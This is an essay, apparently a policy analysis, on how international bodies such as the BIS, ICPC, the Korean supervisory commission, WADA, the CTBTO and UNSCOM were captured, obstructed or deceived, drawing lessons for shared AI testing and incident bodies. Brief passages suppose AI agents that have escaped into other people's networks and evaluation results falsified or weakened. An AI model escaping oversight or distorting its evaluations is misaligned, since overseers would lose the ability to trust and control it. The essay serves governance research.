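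European central bankers wanted to keep the BIS and lobbied against its abolition. In November 1947 Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France and Italy chose it to run a system for settling payments between them. By early 1948 governments had set the Bretton Woods resolution aside. That May the BIS agreed to hand over 3,740 kilograms of gold, and Britain, France and the United States waived all further claims over looted gold that Germany had transferred to the bank.

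The ICPC recovered even sooner. Officials from 17 countries met in Brussels in June 1946, moved the headquarters to Paris and elected new leaders. They initially left out Germany and Austria, which had been among the organisation's most influential members. In 1956 it adopted a new constitution, which bars it from political, military, religious or racial activities. A body can therefore survive hostile control if its members still need the service it provides, but neither recovery began until Germany had lost the war.

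### Why Germany captured only one of them

The two organisations differed in several ways that affected how much control Germany could gain.

| | ICPC | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Vienna, which Germany annexed, and later Berlin | Basel, in neutral Switzerland |
| President | Head of the Vienna police, then of the German Security Police | An American from 1940 to 1946 |
| Staff | Austrians whom the Nazis trusted, alongside German police | Managers in contact with both the French and German central banks |
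| Assets | Files that added little to what Germany already had | Gold and investments, more than half of them in Germany |
| Cost of leaving | Low, at least for the FBI | Probably higher, because members had money in the bank and expected to need it after the war |

The location of its headquarters and its succession rule did the most damage to the ICPC, because together they let Germany gain both the headquarters and the presidency by annexing Austria alone. Either alone would have been less dangerous. If the presidency had rotated, Germany would still have held the files and staff in Vienna, but members abroad would have had a legitimate leader to follow. The BIS was safer in Basel, but partly by luck, since its statutes would hardly have stopped a German army. From May to October 1940 it operated from a hotel in Château d'Oex, further from the border, in line with a Swiss plan to evacuate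 exposed regions.

Today's AI bodies also depend on their hosts. Britain coordinates the International Network and China hosts WAICO, so a policy change in either country could affect the other members. Neither arrangement gives an outsider the control that Germany gained over the ICPC in 1938, but members should still know who would take charge if the host became hostile.

Staff continuity helped Germany because Dressler knew the members and could write to them as the same secretary general they had dealt with for 15 years. The headquarters also needed few changes. After the move to Berlin, its search form gained one new entry, for race. Deflem argues that the ICPC's independence made this easier, because its founders had built a technical organisation that would work for whoever ran it. This seems to be only part of the explanation, since the BIS was just as technical and Germany did not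 take it over. But the BIS also kept serving Germany by following its normal procedures, so expertise and a neutral president were no guarantee against misuse.

Germany had less reason to seize the BIS because it could use the bank without running it. The BIS depended on German interest payments, which Germany could make with stolen gold. Capturing the ICPC gave Germany offices and files but not the cooperation of foreign police, which was the main benefit the organisation offered. An AI testing body that held only reports would resemble the ICPC in this respect. One that stored model weights would be a more valuable target, because whoever seized the weights could use them without the other members' help.

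Members of the BIS also had more to lose by leaving. If Britain had left early, it would have given up influence over a bank in which it had a stake and which its directors expected to help with postwar reconstruction. It would also have left a larger share of the board to Germany and its allies. Britain kept its directors on the board but stopped new business with the bank. This protected Britain's own dealings but did not stop the BIS from accepting Dutch and Belgian gold.

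## What happens when rival members can block each other?

Germany could take over the ICPC because the other members had no practical way to stop it. A body whose rival members can block each other is harder for one of them to capture, but it may be unable to do its work. Blocking kept the inspectors who supervised the Korean armistice from doing their work, and Russia ended two UN inquiries with its veto. But at the Berlin Air Safety Centre, Soviet and Western officers handled flights together for almost 45 years.

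### Inspectors in Korea

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the fighting in Korea and banned both sides from building up their forces there. Each side could bring in up to 35,000 soldiers a month, but only as replacements, and could replace worn-out weapons only one for one with the same type. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had to check that both sides complied.

"Neutral" meant only that a country's troops had not fought in the war. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that had defended South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. The commission stationed teams at five ports and railway towns in the North and five in the South, the only places where troops and weapons could legally enter. Ten mobile teams waited at Panmunjom, between the two armies, to investigate reports of violations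 elsewhere. Each pair of countries supplied half the officers on every team, and nobody had a casting vote.

Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, draws on Swedish, Swiss and Korean accounts to show how little the inspection teams in North Korea saw. North Korean officials demanded two hours' notice of each inspection and refused to show original documents. At Manpo the inspectors checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched what North Korea had reported. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, inspected Sinuiju railway station in November 1953 and found many boxes of apples. He thought the commission would need at least a hundred inspection sites to control what came in.

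The mobile teams could inspect other places only with the commission's agreement. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of an airfield near Sinuiju, where it believed North Korea had secretly brought in fighter jets in shipping containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members doubted that anyone could transport jets this way and at first refused to send a team. When inspectors arrived, they found no jets in containers. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's log to check whether the aircraft there had been at the base since the war, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign, so the commission reported nothing.

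It had also failed to agree on a complaint from the other side. In August 1953 North Korea and China had asked for an investigation of three prison camps in the South, where they said the UN Command was obstructing the North Korean Red Cross. The Swiss and Swedish members rejected another request from the two countries, for an inspection connected with an incident involving an F-51 fighter, according to a memorandum in the State Department's files.

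Access in the South was better at first, though Grafström complained that the UN Command handled its reports on weapons carelessly. From April 1954 the South imposed restrictions like the North's. The inspectors could no longer see original documents and had to apply before checking troop movements. Some South Koreans also wanted the inspectors out, and in August 1955 railway workers and war veterans tried to storm their compound near Inchon. American troops used tear gas to hold them back.

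### Why the inspections ended

By then the UN Command wanted to modernise its weapons, and its commander proposed abolishing the commission in January 1955. Sweden and Switzerland also thought the commission was useless. In 1954 the Swedish member told a UN committee that there had been no control in North Korea "for many months", according to Papers Past's *Arms Inspection In Korea*. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* reports that the two countries preferred to give the commission's work to the Military Armistice Commission, where officers from the two armies already met. But they refused Washington's request to walk out, because they expected leaving to damage their relations with China and the Soviet Union.

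On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it would suspend inspections in the South. It complained that North Korea had filed 162 reports of incoming military equipment, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969 over the same period. The gap could reflect secret rearmament by the North or a real difference in how much equipment the two armies received. The UN Command was also using these figures as evidence against the North, and the commission had never been able to check them properly.

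Washington defended its decision as a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Jonsson considers the suspension itself a violation, because the armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement. The commission's four members agreed to withdraw their teams provisionally. The teams in the South began to leave on 9 June, and those in the North followed within days.

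A year later the UN Command also dropped the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 American nuclear missiles arrived in South Korea. The failure of the inspections had given the Americans a reason to rearm. But they also had a reason to end the inspections because they wanted to rearm, so the breakdown can't be attributed to North Korean obstruction alone.

The commission survived, though the Swiss delegation shrank from 96 people to 14, and its members continued to evaluate reports about troop movements. South Korea became friendlier once the commission could no longer interfere with rearmament. Neither side had let the commission do the job it was created for, but both said that its presence made another war less likely.

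The end of the Cold War upset the balance between members of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea. Poland and Czechoslovakia abandoned communism, and North Korea no longer saw them as friendly. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic in its place and made the delegation leave. It expelled the Polish delegation in 1995. Poland never gave up its seat, and its officers now reach the commission's meetings through South Korea. An AI body that balanced its seats between friends of China and friends of the United States could have the same problem after an election or a change of alliance.

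### Four officers in Berlin

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed Germany together through the Allied Control Council. Major decisions required all four to agree. In March 1948 the Soviet delegation walked out because the Western governments would not give details of an agreement they had made in London about western Germany. Papers Past's *Russian Action in Berlin* reported the Soviet view that the Western powers had broken their agreements and that the Council no longer existed as a four-power body.

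The Berlin Air Safety Centre stayed open in the same building. The Council had set it up in December 1945 to prevent accidents around Berlin and in three air corridors, each 20 miles wide, that ran west from the city across the Soviet zone. A Western officer passed the details of each flight to a Soviet officer, who checked them with Soviet air defence. The Soviet officer could approve the flight, approve it without guaranteeing its safety, or refuse it.

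On 5 April 1948 a Soviet fighter collided with a British airliner near Gatow airfield in Berlin, killing all 15 people on both planes. In June the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals between Berlin and the Western zones. The Western powers supplied the city by air instead, making just over 278,100 flights by the end of September 1949, according to Harrington's *The Air Force Can Deliver Anything*. On the busiest day a plane landed every 62 seconds.

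Soviet officers kept working at the centre throughout the blockade, though their government disputed how the West used the corridors. *Air Traffic to Berlin* (The Press, 1948) reported in July that the official Soviet newspaper in Germany expected new regulations, because the West had ignored repeated demands to follow the existing ones. That autumn, Soviet fighters flew close to several transport planes. In *Soviet Maneuvers Near the Berlin Airlift Corridor*, a series of radio reports for CBS, Downs (1948) noted that the Soviets still posted warnings of their exercises at the centre. He took this as a sign that all four powers feared a careless pilot or gunner could start a serious international incident.

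### Did the shared danger keep the centre open?

Downs's explanation is plausible. A collision could kill people on either side, and neither side could prevent one without knowing where the other's planes were. The officers also revealed few secrets by sharing a flight's route, height and time. In Korea, by contrast, an honest report could have shown that one side was breaking the armistice.

Fear of accidents was not enough, however. In February 1962, the Soviet Union became less careful even as the risk grew. Its officers tried to reserve the air up to 7,000 feet in the corridor to Frankfurt for more than three hours, and up to 7,500 feet in the other two corridors for four hours. The Western controllers answered that nothing in the four-power rules allowed such reservations, according to The Press' *Soviet "Booking" Of Air Space Defied* (1962).

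During the dispute, the Soviets also flew close to Allied planes and refused to guarantee safety in the southern corridor. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* shows that the American ambassador, Walter Dowling, thought they were collecting evidence that the centre could no longer protect flights, so that they could close it and hand control of the air routes to East Germany. The Allies had sent airliners through the reserved space with military crews and no passengers, but had moved four passenger flights to heights the Soviets had approved. Dowling wanted to send passengers through the reserved space too, with fighter cover available, because he believed Western caution was encouraging the Soviets to go further.

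The Americans also tested the rules. Time's *Ceiling Unlimited* describes an officer filing a plan for a transport plane to fly to Berlin at 25,000 feet, far above the 10,000-foot limit that the Soviets claimed for Western aircraft. The Soviet officer protested at once. Both governments were therefore willing to add some risk when they thought it would strengthen their position. They still announced their intentions at the centre, which outlasted the crisis.

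The legal position may have helped. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Berlin Airlift* notes that the Western powers had a written guarantee of air access but only a verbal promise of land access. In *Time*'s view, the centre's real effect was to tie the Soviets to "tacit recognition" of the West's right to fly. This explains why the Western powers valued the centre, but it also gave the Soviets a reason to leave.

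Soviet obstruction also had limited value because Western planes could fly without Soviet help. The British historian Sebastian Cox argues that, unless the airlift failed by itself, the Soviets could only have stopped it with an act of war. If the Soviets had closed the centre, the planes would probably have kept coming and Soviet pilots would have known less about them.

Spandau Prison in Berlin, where the same four powers jointly guarded Nazi war criminals, also survived the Cold War split and closed only after its last prisoner, Rudolf Hess, died in 1987. Its guards faced no danger comparable to a mid-air collision, so the four rivals did not need a shared danger to keep working together. The prison and the air centre each had a narrow job and could do it day to day under rules the four powers had already agreed, whereas the Control Council had to keep making new decisions about Germany's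 future, on which its members wanted opposite things. The danger of accidents probably helped the air centre survive the blockade, but its narrow task and the West's ability to fly anyway seem at least as important.

### The Syria investigation

Even if all five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) support creating an investigation, any one of them can later veto its renewal. Russia used its veto to end an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, whose government was its ally.

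The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, sent a fact-finding mission to Syria in 2014. The mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had. In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. Over the next two years the investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks.

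Their most important case was the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. On 24 October Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry's mandate, two days before the investigators submitted a report that held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed two more proposed extensions in November, one of them for just 30 days, and the mandate expired.

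Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied too heavily on samples and witnesses that others had provided. The criticism was partly fair. The investigators had stayed away from the town for security reasons, and evidence from a site they could not control was open to challenge. They had tried to address this by comparing the chemistry of the samples with Syria's own stocks and checking witnesses' accounts against videos and other records. Russia proposed to continue the inquiry on different terms, but its draft did not win enough votes. Its vetoes then left no UN investigators to revisit the case.

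The inquiry's supporters moved the work to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against, arguing that the decision went beyond the OPCW's treaty and intruded on the Security Council's powers. It also opposed the budget for the new investigators, but the majority approved it that November.

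The new Investigation and Identification Team worked more slowly but reached conclusions. In its first report, published in April 2020, it blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. In later reports, it blamed the air force for attacks on Saraqib and Douma, and Islamic State for one on Marea. The team could build on the OPCW's existing laboratories and fact-finding work.

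The OPCW team did not have the Security Council's backing. The 2015 resolution had called on everyone in Syria to cooperate with the earlier inquiry and give it access to people, places and documents. President Bashar al-Assad's government refused to recognise the new team or let it into the country. The investigators had to rely more on interviews abroad, satellite images, and samples and documents they could obtain without Syria's help. This exposed them to some of the criticisms Russia had made in 2017. Governments that had voted against the team could also call its findings the opinion of one group of states. OPCW members could not secure access to Syria by vote, but after Assad fell in December 2024, the new Syrian authorities invited the organisation back.

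### The North Korea panel

In 2009 the Security Council created a panel of experts to report on violations of its sanctions against North Korea. The panel eventually had eight experts, including one from each of the Council's five permanent members. They could visit countries, inspect seized goods and ask governments for information, and they normally reported twice a year.

Governments could interfere with the panel's work long before anyone ended it. In 2018 Russia objected to a report by the panel's experts that described violations involving Russians. The United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to change the report and blocked the altered version, so both rivals had held it up.

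On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to renew it and China abstained. Russia said that the sanctions no longer reflected conditions on the Korean peninsula and wanted the Council to review them every year. But the panel had been examining reports that North Korea was supplying weapons to Russia for its war in Ukraine, so Russia had a direct interest in stopping the panel's work. The panel closed at the end of April.

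A veto ended the monitoring, but the sanctions remained in force because they had no expiry date. Russia could have lifted them only with a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

In October 2024 eleven countries announced a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The team's first report, in May 2025, described military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including arms transfers and the deployment of North Korean troops. Russia could no longer delay such findings or negotiate over their wording.

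The team cannot speak for the UN, and no Council resolution requires other governments to answer its questions. It relies mainly on public information and what its members collect themselves. China and Russia, through which much of North Korea's trade passes, can ignore it. It is uncertain how much access was lost, because both countries had often given the old panel little help. The loss of legitimacy is clearer. The Chinese and Russian governments could not easily dismiss a finding as American propaganda when their own experts had accepted it, whereas the new team consists of the United States and countries that work closely with it.

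### When obstruction stopped the work

The power to obstruct did different amounts of damage in these bodies because they depended on their members for different things.

| Body | What a rival could withhold | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Korean commission | Access to its territory and agreement to a joint report | Inspections ended after less than three years, but the commission remained |
| Berlin Air Safety Centre | Approval of a flight or a guarantee of its safety | Western planes kept flying and the centre stayed open until the end of 1990 |
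| Syria investigation | Renewal of the mandate | The inquiry closed, and a majority in the OPCW created another with less access |
| North Korea panel | Renewal of the mandate | The panel closed, and eleven states created another without UN authority |

Obstruction was most effective when the other members could not do the work themselves. A majority vote could not have sent Swedish inspectors unannounced to a North Korean railway yard. In Berlin, the Western powers controlled the planes and could fly them without the Soviet officer's cooperation. The Syria and North Korea inquiries were intermediate cases, because their supporters could gather a good deal of evidence elsewhere but could not replace everything the UN bodies had offered.

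Bodies with expiring mandates were also easier to obstruct. The two UN inquiries needed the Security Council to renew them, so one veto was enough to end them. The Korean commission and the Berlin centre continued unless somebody acted to close them, and governments hesitated to take the blame for that. But a permanent mandate protects only a body's existence. The Korean commission still exists, though its inspections ended 70 years ago.

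Rivals were also more likely to let a body do its job when they could not predict whom it would embarrass. Soviet and Western officers both needed warnings about aircraft, whereas Russia could foresee that the Khan Shaykhun report might blame its ally. In Korea, each side wanted the other inspected but resisted inspections on its own territory.

A US–China channel for AI incidents would resemble the Berlin centre if both governments used it for urgent messages about agents that had already escaped into other people's networks. Each would benefit from an early warning and could still defend its own systems if the other stopped answering. But a laboratory accident is easier to hide than a plane, so the channel would work less well for incidents that only one government knew about.

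Joint tests of unreleased models would be closer to the Korean inspections. A Chinese or American developer could end the testing by withholding its model, or weaken it by allowing only tests it had prepared for. The other members could still test open-weight models and report what they found, much like the monitoring team for North Korea, but they could not make the other side open its records or accept the result.

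## What happens when a member falsifies evidence or spies through inspections?

Deception is harder to deal with than a veto or a refused inspection because the body appears to be working normally. For almost four years, Russia's anti-doping laboratory reported drug-taking athletes as clean while remaining an accredited part of an international testing system. In two other cases, Russian stations in a nuclear-test monitoring network stopped sending data after an accident, and the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to collect intelligence for itself.

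### How positive tests disappeared in Moscow

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) coordinates drug testing in sport through national agencies and accredited laboratories. Russia's accredited laboratory, in Moscow, reported its results to WADA's shared database and also kept internal records. Each athlete's urine sample is split between an A bottle, which the laboratory tests first, and a sealed B bottle, which it keeps in case of a dispute.

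In 2016 WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate claims by the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) described a simple system that ran from late 2011 to August 2015. When the first test of a sample suggested a banned drug, staff stopped testing it and sent the bottle number to an intermediary, who got the athlete's name from the Russian anti-doping agency, RUSADA. The deputy sports minister, Yuri Nagornykh, then gave one of two orders. "Quarantine" meant the laboratory should finish the test as usual. "Save" meant it should report the sample to WADA as negative and change its own records to match.

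McLaren found 643 positive first tests that had gone through this system, and called that a minimum because he lacked full access to Russian records. He found the ministry's orders for 577 of them. More than half of the orders for Russian athletes were "save", while 88 per cent of those for foreigners were "quarantine", so not all 643 positives disappeared. McLaren's witnesses said the ministry tended to save medal winners and promising athletes.

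The system did not work when foreign experts were in the building, as they were at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, so staff there passed bottles at night through a hole in the wall to a room outside the laboratory's secure area. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, took away the sealed B bottles and brought them back open. Staff then replaced the urine with clean urine the athlete had provided earlier, adding salt or water to match the density recorded on the original paperwork.

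In December 2014 WADA announced that it would collect the roughly 10,000 samples stored in Moscow. McLaren found that the laboratory then destroyed about 8,000 of them, far more than the 1,417 an earlier commission had counted. Rodchenkov listed 37 of the remaining samples as dangerous because the laboratory had falsely reported them as negative. He told McLaren that FSB agents opened the bottles overnight and that his staff refilled them with whatever clean urine they could find.

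### Checking the whistleblower

Rodchenkov was a problematic witness because he had helped run the scheme and had designed a hard-to-detect steroid mixture for athletes. McLaren also did not interview anyone living in Russia, partly because people there had been afraid to speak to the earlier commission. He therefore needed physical evidence.

His team located 26 of the 37 samples in a Swiss laboratory and had an expert examine 13 of the bottles under a microscope. Rodchenkov had said that one of the 13 had never been opened, but the expert did not know which. The expert found scratches inside the caps of the other 12 and none in that one. DNA tests showed that one athlete's urine did not match the sample he had given in Sochi, that two samples under another athlete's name came from different people, and that a third athlete's bottle held urine from two women.

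These tests confirm that someone tampered with the bottles and make the rest of Rodchenkov's account more believable. In December, McLaren (2016) concluded in *The Independent Person 2nd Report* that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in the cover-up or benefited from it. There was evidence against these athletes, but sports authorities still had to decide whether each had broken the rules.

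### The database Russia handed over

In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's internal database, covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. It contained apparent positives that the laboratory had never reported. To find out which were real, WADA needed the original data and any surviving samples, but the Russian authorities had sealed the laboratory for a criminal investigation and would not release the samples.

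WADA had declared RUSADA non-compliant in 2015. It reinstated the agency in September 2018 on condition that it received the data by the end of the year. WADA got the data late, when its team copied more than 23 terabytes in Moscow between 10 and 17 January 2019. In April, Russia sent 2,262 stored samples.

The new database was missing hundreds of apparent positives that were in the whistleblower's copy, according to a WADA statement republished by Sports Integrity Initiative (2019). Investigators also recovered deleted files from the Russian disks, and these matched the whistleblower's copy. The recovered files were important because a Russian-commissioned expert argued that nobody could verify where the whistleblower's copy had come from, and that objection did not apply to disks Russia itself had supplied.

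The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020) gives the fullest account of the tampering. The arbitrators found "deliberate, sophisticated and brazen" changes to the data, made between November 2018 and January 2019, some while WADA's team was copying it. The laboratory's system administrator admitted setting the system's date back to 2015, deleting files and removing log entries. Someone had also altered stored messages to make it look as if Rodchenkov and a colleague had run an extortion scheme, which the arbitrators considered worse than the deletions.

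### Four years of penalties become two

*WADA bans Russia from major global competitions for four years* reports that WADA announced a four-year ban on Russia in December 2019. RUSADA disputed the ban before it took effect, so WADA had to take the case to court and prove its claims. A year later the court upheld the finding against RUSADA but halved the ban and softened most of the penalties.

| | What WADA asked for | What the court ordered |
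|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years | Two years, to 16 December 2022 |
| Athletes | Could compete as neutrals only if they showed that the scheme did not implicate them | Could compete as neutrals unless already suspended or excluded |
| National symbols | No flag, national colours or use of the name "Russia" | No official use of the flag, but national colours allowed and limited use of the name |
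| Government officials | Exclusion of a very broad group, including army and police officers from the rank of captain | Exclusion of a narrower group, with an exception for guests of the host country's leader |
| Heads of the Russian Olympic and Paralympic committees | Exclusion from major events | No restriction |
| Hosting | No Olympics or world championships, and no bid for the 2032 Games | No hosting of, or bidding for, Olympics or world championships during the two years |

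WADA did not accuse RUSADA of changing the data, and RUSADA later complained that it had never controlled the database, according to Inside the Games (2020). The court held RUSADA responsible anyway. The arbitrators reasoned that if a national agency could avoid penalties by blaming its government, any government willing to interfere could do so without consequences. RUSADA's director general had written in 2019 that "we were betrayed", and according to The New York Times' *Russia Altered Thousands Of Tests, Drug Chief Admits* (2019), he publicly acknowledged the alterations.

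The tampering still helped some athletes. WADA's investigators concluded that it had seriously damaged 145 cases, nearly half of the 298 that looked most suspicious, according to Inside the Games. They could show that someone had deleted evidence but could not recover all of it, and the penalties on Russia were not proof that any particular athlete had taken drugs.

Russian officials blamed a malfunctioning database and human error, according to Sports Integrity Initiative (2019). TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that they accepted that some information had disappeared but disputed WADA's interpretation. The system administrator described his work as routine maintenance, but he missed the hearing with what RUSADA said was pneumonia, so WADA's lawyers could not question him. RUSADA also complained, reasonably, that it was unfair not to receive every file from the whistleblower's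 copy. The arbitrators answered that the other evidence was enough to prove tampering. They concluded that Russian authorities had been involved, but it is much less clear who gave the orders.

### The stations that went silent

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect secret nuclear tests. Some detect shock waves in the ground, the sea or the air. Others, called radionuclide stations, draw air through filters to detect radioactive particles. The stations send their data to Vienna, but their host countries operate them, according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times.

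On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. American experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days after the explosion, the two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting (Gordon, 2019, *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast*). Two more stopped in the following days. These four were more than half of Russia's radionuclide stations, which numbered seven according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) and six according to *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (RFE/RL, 2019).

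The CTBTO noticed the outage without a whistleblower because it expects regular data from every station. When it contacted the Russian operators, they blamed communication and network problems. Its head, Lassina Zerbo, then made the outage public. By 20 August two stations were working again. The CTBTO did not punish Russia, which said it had no obligation to share radiation data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global network’s nuclear sensors in Russia went offline*.

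Russia may have been telling the truth about the technical problems. Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considered how likely it was that several detectors would fail together by chance. A rough calculation shows why people were suspicious. If each of seven stations were out of service one day in ten, and they failed independently, four or more would be down together about one day a year. That day would be unlikely to fall just after a nuclear accident. But if the stations shared a network connection, one fault could take several of them offline, and the calculation would not apply.

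Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center, an American institute that studies weapons proliferation, thought that Russia had stopped the transmissions to withhold information about the accident. She told DW that the stations had probably continued to record. If so, Russia could have sent the missing data later, but the recipients would have had to decide whether to believe the data were complete.

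### What other countries' stations could detect

Russia could not hide the explosion itself. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that four stations in the network detected an event at the same time. Shock waves cross borders, and so can radioactive particles if the wind carries them. Zerbo said the CTBTO was analysing data from other stations on or near the likely path of the plume. To conceal a large release of radiation, a host would have to stop its neighbours' stations from sending data as well as its own.

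Distant stations are a poor substitute for nearby ones, however. The plume spreads out as it travels, so a small release may become too faint to measure, and some radioactive isotopes, which can be the most informative ones, decay within hours. In the Russian case, foreign sensors could show that something had happened, but local samples were needed to help explain it. University of Vienna (2019) listed reasons to doubt that a reactor had been involved, then added on 26 August that newly reported isotopes pointed to a reactor accident after all. Russia's own weather service had published those measurements, from samples taken close to the site.

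The network was also designed to detect nuclear test explosions, which release far more energy than the Nyonoksa accident did. The missing data is therefore a reason to worry about how much a host country can withhold, but it is not evidence that Russia could have hidden a nuclear test.

### Listening devices in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could visit any site without notice, take samples and install cameras. Most were experts on loan from governments, which usually kept paying them.

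Iraq often moved or hid material before the inspectors arrived. According to Global Policy Forum, UN officials suspected that Iraqi officials assigned to the UN were reporting on the inspectors' movements. UNSCOM responded by listening in on the Iraqi security units that hid the material. Time reported that inspectors first carried radio scanners around the country in backpacks and that Israel's intelligence agency had provided the scanners. By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, worried that an Iraqi search would expose the people carrying this equipment.

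American newspapers revealed the operation in January 1999, and the Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. It said it had installed equipment to intercept coded Iraqi radio messages at UNSCOM's request. The Arms Control Association reported that the Americans gave Butler and his American deputy the messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) quoted officials who called the extra intelligence a by-product of the inspections and denied that it was part of a joint effort to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The officials also blamed Iraq for using the same security units to guard its leader and its weapons.

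In March Gellman (1999) reported a second operation, which UNSCOM had not requested and did not know about. Drawing on American government employees and classified documents, he wrote that the technicians who installed a relay system for UNSCOM's cameras in 1996 hid antennas in it to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this was separate from the radio interception that the administration had confirmed. Former inspectors later told the Los Angeles Times (2002) about a "black box" in Baghdad that sent intercepted calls, mixed in with UN data, to the US National Security Agency.

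In the confirmed operation, UNSCOM's leaders accepted American help and should have expected the Americans to learn more than they shared. If Gellman's account is right, the United States also deceived the inspectors it was supposed to be helping. The administration did not publicly confirm the alleged deception.

### The damage to the inspectors

Some reports said the intercepted messages had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and UNSCOM never went back. According to a press report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan privately found the evidence of American misuse convincing, but Butler insisted that his inspectors were not spies.

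Iraq had made that accusation for years, and Washington's admission made it much harder to dismiss. Iraq had stopped cooperating with UNSCOM several months before the revelations appeared, so they were not the only cause of the breakdown, but they made it harder for UNSCOM to return. FAIR, an American group that criticises media coverage, quotes a later New York Times article saying that the UN replaced UNSCOM after Saddam called it an American spy operation and refused to deal with it. FAIR complained that the newspaper presented the spying as a mere accusation, although its own reporter had earlier treated it as fact.

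In December 1999 the Security Council created a successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Unlike their predecessors, its inspectors were UN employees, and the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Their salaries came from UN-supervised sales of Iraqi oil instead of from their home countries. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, also wanted governments to give intelligence to the inspectors and get none in return.

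These rules removed the most obvious conflict of interest, because governments no longer paid the inspectors' salaries. But an inspector could still secretly work for a government, and UNMOVIC still needed governments' intelligence to decide where to look. The Los Angeles Times reported sharp debate about that dependence as the new inspectors prepared to enter Iraq. The inspectors worked there for less than four months before the American-led invasion in March 2003, too short a time to show whether the new rules would have prevented another case of spying.

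### A national institute that tests its own country's models

In all three cases, outsiders learned what had happened from evidence the member responsible did not fully control. WADA had a smuggled copy of the database, the CTBTO had other countries' sensors, and reporters in Washington had officials willing to talk. Whether a shared AI body would have comparable evidence depends on what its members do for it.

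An institute that tested its own country's models and reported the scores to other members would be in the same position as the Moscow laboratory. Its government could tell it to report a dangerous model as safe, and the other members would see only the false score. Accreditation would not prevent this, since the Moscow laboratory was accredited throughout the scheme. Observers would help only while they were present, and might lead the institute to cheat more elaborately, as the Russians did at Sochi.

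Unlike the samples WADA stores, an exact copy of a model does not decay, and anyone can check whether the stored file has changed, so other members could randomly recheck old results. But they would need a copy of the model and, as with Huawei's software, a way to confirm that it matched the version in use.

Fraud would also be harder to prove in AI evaluations than in sports drug testing, where finding a man's DNA in a woman's urine sample leaves little room for an innocent explanation. An institute that reports a suspiciously low score may have lied or may just be bad at eliciting the model's capabilities, and investigators would need its prompts, settings and transcripts to tell the difference.

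### A government that controls the monitoring equipment

The Russian radionuclide stations resemble equipment that a government might operate in its own data centres to show other members how developers use their chips. If the equipment reported continuously, the others would notice when it stopped, as the CTBTO noticed when the Russian stations did. A failure to report through the planned US–China incident channel would be harder to notice, because silence could also mean that nothing had happened.

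The comparison fails on outside detection. Other countries can detect the tremors from an explosion whether or not the host admits to it, but an accident inside an AI laboratory may leave no trace elsewhere. Other members might therefore learn about incidents that spread beyond the developer, as the Hugging Face attack did, but miss the earlier failures that could have warned them.

### An evaluator that works for its own government

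An intelligence service might use an evaluator's access to a foreign model much as American agencies used UNSCOM's access. The evaluator could run the agreed tests honestly and still tell its own government about unpublished flaws or how the developer protects its systems. American and Chinese institutes could both be suspected of this because they have links to other parts of their governments.

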